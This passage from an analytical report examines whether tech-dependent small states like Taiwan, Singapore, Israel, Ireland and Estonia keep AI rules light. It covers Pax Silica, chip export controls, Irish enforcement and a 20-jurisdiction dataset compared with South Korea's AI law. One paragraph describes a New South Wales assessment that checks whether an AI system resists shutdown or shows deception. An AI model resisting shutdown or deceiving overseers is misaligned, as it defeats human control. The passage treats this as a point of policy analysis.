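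Taiwan now takes part in the group without having signed the declaration. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security* suggests this is deliberate, because it includes Taiwan while avoiding the political and legal difficulties of formal membership. Isabel Hou, a deputy digital minister, attended the group's second summit in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

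Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs discusses AI governance with American officials and has said it wants to align its industrial plans with the US government's AI Action Plan. Taiwan hears much more from the United States, its main protector, than from other governments, so it has less opportunity to compare approaches and look for allies.

### Estonia at the United Nations

Estonia has played an unusually visible role in the UN's work on AI. The General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* names the Dialogue's co-chairs as Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, and Egriselda López of El Salvador.

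Co-chairs can influence which subjects get time and how the organisers summarise the discussion, but they can't make governments agree. The UN dialogue also can't set rules for AI companies. UN talks often pair a richer country with a poorer one as co-chairs, so Estonia's appointment doesn't prove that other states wanted to copy its AI policy.

Chairing is a good role for a country as small as Estonia, because a diplomat can chair a meeting well without a large budget or a domestic frontier model. But a chair is supposed to be neutral, so Tammsaar may have had less freedom to argue for Estonia's interests.

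### Pax Silica and the pledge on regulation

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other things that AI needs. Israel and Singapore were among the first seven signatories, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August 2026. The European Commission has also signed for the EU, which includes Ireland (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

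The declaration places very few legal demands on its signatories. In the Government of Lithuania's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they "encourage", "support" and "endeavor". They mention trustworthy AI but do not promise to test models or report serious incidents. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information promptly described the text as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). That probably mattered to a government that wants Chinese companies to keep investing, since Ang (2025) notes in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* that none of Singapore's neighbours had signed at the time.

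At the June 2026 summit, 35 countries and regions signed a second document that is more relevant to AI rules. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" that helps companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

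Estonia signed this statement on the day it became an observer in Pax Silica. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that a digital nation had to keep pace with a new era in the world economy (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reports that all Pax Silica members also signed, which would include Israel and Singapore.

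Signing the statement didn't release Estonia from the EU AI Act, so an Estonian company that sells hiring software will have the same duties in December 2027 as if Estonia hadn't signed. The statement could matter more in Israel or Singapore, where ministers are still deciding whether to pass general AI laws and an American diplomat could remind them of what they had signed. But both governments already preferred light rules, so it would be hard to show that the statement had changed their minds.

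In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused and centred on the United States. Members may also disagree about how much to rely on American technology. Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" in an essay quoted in Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*. But Taiwan's premier has made "sovereign AI" a national aim, and the head of Israel's AI Directorate has warned against foreign control of the systems his country runs on. The American order that barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models gave both officials reason to worry.

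### Israel's closeness to Washington

Israel's choices have closely followed those of the United States. The two countries signed the Council of Europe convention on the same day, endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and helped to found Pax Silica. Neither is on the list of countries that signed the Paris statement. The main difference is the testing network, which the United States helped to found and Israel hasn't joined.

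Israel's choices on the five texts don't show that Washington told it what to do. Britain made the same choices on all five, and Israel was on poor terms with France, which hosted the Paris summit. Japan also depends on American protection but signed in Paris, so an ally can disagree with Washington about a non-binding text without obvious punishment.

Israel also benefits from Pax Silica in ways unrelated to AI rules. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes a photograph of Helberg with the head of Israel's AI Directorate and a minister from the United Arab Emirates. Helberg compared the group with the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that established relations between Israel and several Arab states. A government that wants such ties, as well as American chips and weapons, has good reasons to avoid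 a dispute over AI regulation.

### Chip export controls

American chip controls restrict companies much more than any of these declarations do. They are meant to stop China and other rivals from getting advanced chips for military and other AI uses. They may make it harder for some developers to train dangerous models, but they don't require anyone to make a model safer.

US export controls reach Taiwan because the United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips if the factory used American software or equipment, and TSMC relies on both. In November 2024, after one of TSMC's chips turned up in a Huawei product, the US government ordered the company to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

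Taiwan tightened its own export controls in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to a list of buyers that Taiwanese companies can't supply without a permit. This fits the earlier prediction that Taiwan's export controls would follow American wishes. But Taiwan also has its own reason to deny China advanced technology, since China threatens to invade it, so it might have done much the same without American pressure.

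Singapore's position is more delicate because it trades with both countries and makes few of the chips in question. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sends many of its invoices to customers in Singapore. A trade minister told parliament in February 2025 that less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered there. The rest of the chips billed to Singapore went to other countries, so American officials suspected that some ended up in China.

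Later that month, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore brought the charges under its own fraud law, and the government maintains that it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. It also says that companies must not use their links with Singapore to evade those controls. This lets Singapore help Washington without formally accepting American law, which looks much like the selective alignment Tran describes.

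South Korea shows what a dependent country can gain by bargaining. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. Tran explains that South Korea obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending US equipment to their Chinese factories. In 2025, however, the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers. Because waivers depend on the goodwill of whoever governs in Washington, they give the larger country another means of pressure, as Hirschman would have expected.

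### American pressure on EU digital rules

Ireland depends on the United States for trade as well as for corporation tax. The United States bought about a third of Ireland's goods exports in 2024, similar to the share of Taiwan's that it bought in October 2026.

President Donald Trump has tried to use trade to weaken EU digital rules. In February 2025, he ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that tax or fine American technology companies in ways his government thinks unfair. That August, he threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations.

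The EU negotiates trade for all its members, so the United States usually sets tariffs in response to what the whole EU does. If an Irish regulator went easy on Google, Irish exporters would probably face the same tariffs as before. Tariff threats therefore give Ireland more reason to ask other governments to soften a common rule, or the Commission to delay a fine, than to relax its own enforcement. These discussions take place mostly in private.

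Irish regulators haven't visibly backed down. In November and December 2025, Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, opened investigations into X, TikTok and LinkedIn under the EU's law on online platforms. The Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million in September 2026. A country that was giving in to Washington would probably not have opened three investigations in two months, though these cases concern ordinary harms and opening an investigation is easier than finishing one.

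### Do these states choose cheap commitments?

Nearly everything in the table at the start costs industry nothing. That doesn't show that dependence on technology companies makes governments avoid costly promises, because governments without large tech sectors have signed the same texts. The evidence would be stronger if the five had refused a costly agreement that similar but less dependent states had accepted, but outside the EU no such agreement has been on offer.

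Singapore has spent years on tests, research meetings and advice, all of which could make other countries more comfortable with its AI products. It has not yet promised, at home or abroad, to keep untested advanced models off its market. Its proposal for a UN convention on AI safety could change this if the text contained real duties for developers and Singapore accepted them.

The chip controls show that dependence can also lead a state to accept costs. Taiwan's government supported the restrictions even though TSMC lost Chinese customers. In this case, the country's relationship with its protector mattered more than the interests of one industry.

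Ireland and Estonia, like the other 25 EU governments, backed the final text of the AI Act in February 2024, although it placed binding duties on start-ups in Tallinn and on the American companies in Dublin. The Act requires far more of companies in the two countries than any other international AI agreement that either has joined.

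## Is dependence the cause, or something else?

Dependence on technology companies explains only part of how these five states regulate AI. It does not explain well why Israel, Taiwan and Singapore have no binding duties for developers of the most advanced models, because nearly every country outside the EU lacks them too. South Korea is the clearest exception, and it also relies heavily on technology exports. The main rival explanations, including EU membership and the absence of local frontier developers, each fit some cases better.

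### Why five dependent states aren't enough

Finding light AI rules in four of the five states would not be strong evidence that dependence weakens regulation if eight in every ten countries also had light rules. The five depend on technology to different degrees, but they also differ in size, law, alliances and wealth, and with so few cases almost any explanation will seem to fit.

A better test would match each state with a similar one that depends less on technology. Israel and Switzerland, for example, both have high incomes and roughly ten million people, but Switzerland earns more from medicines, machinery and watches. The match is imperfect because Switzerland faces no comparable military threat.

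Following one state over time avoids some of these problems, since its geography and legal tradition hardly change. Ireland allows a rough test. Between 2017 and 2024, a few companies paid a growing share of its corporation tax, so if dependence made the Data Protection Commission lenient, it should have become more lenient over those years. But the clearest signs of leniency date from before 2024, which goes against the simplest version of the argument.

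Researchers could also compare how different regulators apply the same law. From December 2027, hiring software will face the same high-risk duties throughout the EU. The comparison would need several years of cases, but if Irish regulators treated Microsoft's products more gently than a small company's, and Danish regulators treated both alike, dependence would be a good explanation.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

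Schwab and colleagues made the most detailed comparison so far, covering the EU, France, Germany and 17 jurisdictions elsewhere, including Japan, Kenya and Peru. In June and July 2026, they searched for laws, bills, strategies and official guidance. They kept a document only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or contained a provision aimed at a risk specific to it.

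They then looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Each record covered one relevant section of a document and gave its exact wording, its legal force and who had to comply. An AI model proposed most of the records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text. They also recorded when a full search found nothing.

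The result was 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding national provisions of their own.

Of the 136 provisions on testing and verification, 90 involve self-assessment and only six are binding. At most one of those six binds a model developer outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that none does, but their detailed results include an article of South Korea's AI law. Rules on severe risks are especially rare. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities.

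### The three states beside their peers

The table compares Israel, Singapore and Taiwan with some of the others. The first four rows show economies that rely heavily on technology exports. A blank cell means the researchers published no total.

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Singapore | 13 | 27 | 2–4 (estimate) |
| Taiwan | | | 4–8 (estimate) |
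| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Australia | 13 | 45 | 3–6 (estimate) |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | | 0 |

The estimates come from subtracting the published counts from 85, on the assumption that Schwab and colleagues list the remaining jurisdictions in descending order.

Among the 17 jurisdictions outside the EU, three of the four technology exporters have at least one binding national provision, compared with six of the other 13. If dependence weakened rules, we would expect the opposite. But four jurisdictions picked at random from the 17 would include at least three with binding provisions about a third of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The grouping is also debatable. If Japan counts as a technology exporter, the comparison becomes three of five against six of 12.

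Requiring only one binding provision is a lenient test, because a ban on election deepfakes counts as much as a duty to assess an advanced model. A stricter test is whether a country imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI across the whole economy. South Korea is the only country outside the EU that does.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding AI bills in the sample, while several countries with larger AI industries rely on voluntary measures. This pattern is more favourable to the dependence explanation. Schwab and colleagues ask whether regulation becomes less ambitious as the AI industry grows, but they don't claim to have shown it. None of the four bills has passed, so they don't yet impose any costs on companies. Chile's has been in its legislature since 2024. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings,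 and the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. A country can evidently struggle to pass an AI law even if it has no large AI industry to protect.

### What the counts miss

More provisions don't necessarily mean stricter rules. Singapore has more than three times as many provisions as Israel, but banks would probably pay more attention to the Israeli document that tells financial firms to report suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes through the existing system for reporting money laundering. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but doesn't set that level.

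The researchers also left out court rulings, so the Israeli Supreme Court's chatbot decision isn't counted. They excluded defence and national security because many of the rules in those areas are secret. They based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

The results for Taiwan are the hardest to use. Schwab and colleagues say Taiwan has no general binding law, so they apparently left out the AI Basic Act, perhaps because it contains so little about general-purpose models. They also contradict themselves on whether Taiwan has any testing provisions.

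The sample covers Ireland and Estonia only through EU law. France and Germany have 15 provisions of their own between them, none binding, which gives some idea of what might have been found in Ireland and Estonia. These counts don't measure how strictly a country enforces its rules, which is the main question about Ireland.

### South Korea's binding law

South Korea is the best comparison for Taiwan. Both export chips, rely on American protection and face a hostile neighbour. Their "basic acts" on AI took effect eight days apart in January 2026. South Korea's law places duties on companies, while Taiwan's places nearly all duties on the government.

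In *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*, Chiang and Chan describe three categories of AI in the Korean law. A system counts as "high-impact" based on what people use it for, "high-performance" based on how much computing power its training took, and generative based on what it can do. One product can belong to all three categories.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read CT scans. The software counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect patients' lives or safety. The companies responsible must assess its effects beforehand, tell people they are dealing with AI, and keep the system safe and reliable while it is in use. But several parties could be responsible, including the software developer, the manufacturer that builds the software into a scanner, and the hospital. In their August 2025 article, Chiang and Chan report that one lawyer feared contract disputes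 over who had to notify patients. The detailed rules came later and may have settled some of these questions.

Duties like these mostly address ordinary harms. The high-performance category comes closer to addressing severe risks, but it covers only models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, are state of the art and meet a test of how serious their effects could be. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would probably face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's.

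Schwab and colleagues found no Korean developer that had trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of July 2026. South Korea's duties for the most powerful models therefore fell on foreign companies and put little burden on local ones. The law also doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it has no system for reporting serious incidents. Incident reporting appears only in voluntary guidelines for financial firms. In mid-2026, the government was consulting on further rules for high-performance AI that might fill part of this gap.

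The penalties are so small that they would matter little to a company like Samsung. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is 30 million won (about US$21,700), while the EU's maximum for breaking its own transparency rules is at least €15 million for a large company. South Korea's science ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect.

But South Korea's authorities can also demand data, inspect a company's premises, order it to fix a problem and suspend its service. For a popular chatbot, a week's suspension would probably cost far more than the fine. Taiwan's Act gives regulators none of these powers over AI companies, and Singapore has no general AI law that could grant them. Low fines and the grace period make South Korea's approach less different from Taiwan's and Singapore's than it first appears, but these powers still clearly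 set it apart.

South Korea relies on technology exports and still passed a binding AI law, which weakens the idea that such reliance keeps countries from regulating AI. The case is less useful for testing the narrower prediction that governments spare the companies they depend on, because South Korea's chipmakers, like Taiwan's, have little to lose from rules on AI products. However, South Korea passed the law even though it affects the country's own AI developers, such as the search company Naver.

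### Soft law without dependence

Australia exports mostly minerals and energy, so it has little reason to fear technology companies leaving. Yet it relies mainly on soft law, which accounts for 10 of its 13 documents in Schwab and colleagues' dataset. Its binding rules are all sector-specific. One of them, an online safety standard, applies to internet services but not to the developers of the models they use.

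The state of New South Wales goes further, but only for its own agencies, which must use an assessment that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. The assessment is one of the few official documents in the sample to address loss of control, and it places no duty on private developers in general.

A government can also fear driving away an industry it hopes to attract. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada prefers sector rules because it prioritises commercialising AI. Taiwan's politicians had a similar motive for being lenient toward an AI software industry that barely exists yet. If this motive is common, the countries with light rules will include many that don't depend on technology, and a comparison based on current exports or taxes won't detect the motive.

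Switzerland's only document in the dataset is non-binding and contains just prohibitions. An expert reviewer attributed this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU AI Act, which Swiss companies must follow when they sell in the EU. Israeli exporters are in much the same position. If access to the EU market is enough to explain the Swiss approach, it may also explain part of Israel's.

### What statistical studies have tested

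Statistical research on AI regulation is of little use for studying small states. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers only the G20, a group of large economies, and none of the five states is a member in its own right. The dataset also counts broad and narrow laws equally.

*Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) covers the jurisdictions that had introduced the most AI laws, plus South Korea. This selection is sensible for a survey of AI law, but it leaves out places that decided not to legislate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers eight jurisdictions, including Singapore. It scores each government's policies as written and excludes the country's economy and computing power from the score. Researchers could therefore later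 test whether the economy predicts the score, though eight cases would be too few for a reliable answer.

National AI strategies don't follow economic lines very closely. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* grouped them by how governments talk about regulating AI and what they want from it. It put Germany with Saudi Arabia, and the United States with Bangladesh and Brazil. These groups would be surprising if a country's industries determined its priorities. But strategies record what governments say, and a government can promise trustworthy AI without imposing any legal requirements.

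American states are useful to compare because they share a constitution and a currency. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* uses measures of income, poverty and "human capital", which includes education, patents and business incubators. Human capital comes closest to measuring the tech sector, but a state can have many skilled workers without relying on two companies for an eighth of its tax revenue.

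The Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance*, a Cambridge research project, studies why some governments move from broad principles to concrete commitments and others don't. It has not published an answer yet. A direct test would have to measure both a country's tech dependence and how much its AI rules cost the companies it depends on. Counting laws would not be enough, because it would give a warning label requirement the same weight as a ban.

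### EU membership

EU membership explains Ireland's and Estonia's binding AI rules better than dependence does. France and Germany depend much less on a few technology companies, but the EU AI Act binds them too.

Singapore may be the best guide to what Ireland would have done outside the EU. Both countries host the regional headquarters of American companies, inherited much of their law from Britain, and want a reputation for good regulation. Like Singapore, Ireland might well have relied on voluntary testing and guidance, with a few narrow laws.

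EU membership can't explain why Ireland, unlike the other members that commented on the Digital Omnibus, wanted host countries to act first against AI on very large platforms, or why the Data Protection Commission proposed low fines. Dependence on the tech sector remains a plausible explanation for both.

### Security threats

Taiwan, Israel, Estonia and South Korea all face serious military threats, but only Estonia and South Korea have general AI laws that place substantial obligations on companies. Facing a military threat is therefore a poor predictor of how strictly a state regulates hiring software or chatbots.

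Security explains decisions about foreign technology better than dependence does. In February 2025, Taiwan banned public agencies from using services from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, according to a government announcement cited by Ku. Taiwan's chip export controls have a similar motive. Both measures were firm, although Taiwan's AI law consists mostly of principles.

South Korea's law exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, so a government can regulate civilian products without restricting its military. Military needs might still discourage regulation of civilian AI in Israel, where many engineers and companies do both military and civilian work. Schwab and colleagues' dataset can't be used to test this because it excludes defence.

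### Administrative capacity

A shortage of skilled regulators explains enforcement better than it explains the content of laws. It would explain why the Irish data protection regulator is slow with hospitals as well as with Google, and why Estonia wants companies to train their own staff.

Capable governments don't necessarily choose binding law. Japan came first when Schwab and colleagues scored jurisdictions on democracy and AI governance infrastructure, but it has no binding provisions in the dataset. Singapore has the expertise to write detailed tests for AI agents, so a lack of skill can't explain why it keeps them voluntary. Peru has a binding criminal law on AI, although it came second from last in the overall ranking, which also covers economic and military strength.

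Capacity may matter more for how a state copes with outside pressure. In Ku's account, a small state cannot have full control, so it aims to keep its government working while relying on foreign technology. Voluntary rules could serve that aim by keeping options open, particularly for a country like Singapore that needs access to American models. Needing that access is also a form of dependence, but on foreign suppliers, and it would continue even if every technology company left Singapore.

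### Legal tradition

Legal tradition helps explain Singapore's approach. Like the United Kingdom and Australia, Singapore spreads AI rules across guidance and narrow statutes. Israel, whose legal system also has British roots, leaves AI to existing regulators. These countries depend on technology to very different degrees, so their shared legal habits may explain their approaches better than dependence does. But Kenya and Nigeria also inherited British law, and both have drafted broad AI bills.

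Using existing regulators to govern AI is normal almost everywhere. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies that help govern AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role. Israel's decision to rely on its banking supervisor and health ministry therefore needs no special explanation, but its lack of binding AI duties still needs one.

The tradition of the basic act explains less about Taiwan's law than it seems to. South Korea also called its law a basic act, and a researcher at the Korea Legislation Research Institute asked which rules belonged in it and which in other laws. South Korea's parliament still included duties and fines.

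Traditions also affect how much force soft law has. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. Singapore's financial guidelines may work similarly. If so, its rules for banks are closer to a binding law than they appear from the counts.

### No frontier developers

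The absence of local frontier developers best explains the lack of binding rules on severe risks. This explanation applies to all 20 jurisdictions, including those that don't depend on a tech sector. A government that can't influence how a foreign company trains its models has good reason to regulate banks, employers and platforms instead, since it already has power over them.

The EU and South Korea have no frontier developers either, and both place legal obligations on foreign ones. The EU can do this because companies want access to its large market. South Korea's market is much smaller, but it set its threshold high enough that its law covers few models, and it requires less of their developers, so a company has little reason to stop selling there. Singapore or Israel could probably pass a similar law without losing access to the best models, so the absence of local developers explains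 why such laws are rare but doesn't rule them out.

California is the opposite case. It is home to several frontier developers and earns a lot of tax revenue from the technology industry, yet in 2025 it required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. So a government can depend heavily on AI companies and still pass binding rules on severe risks. But California's economy is several times larger than Ireland's, and the companies' founders and many of their best researchers live there, so moving a laboratory out of San Francisco would be much harder than moving patents out of Dublin.
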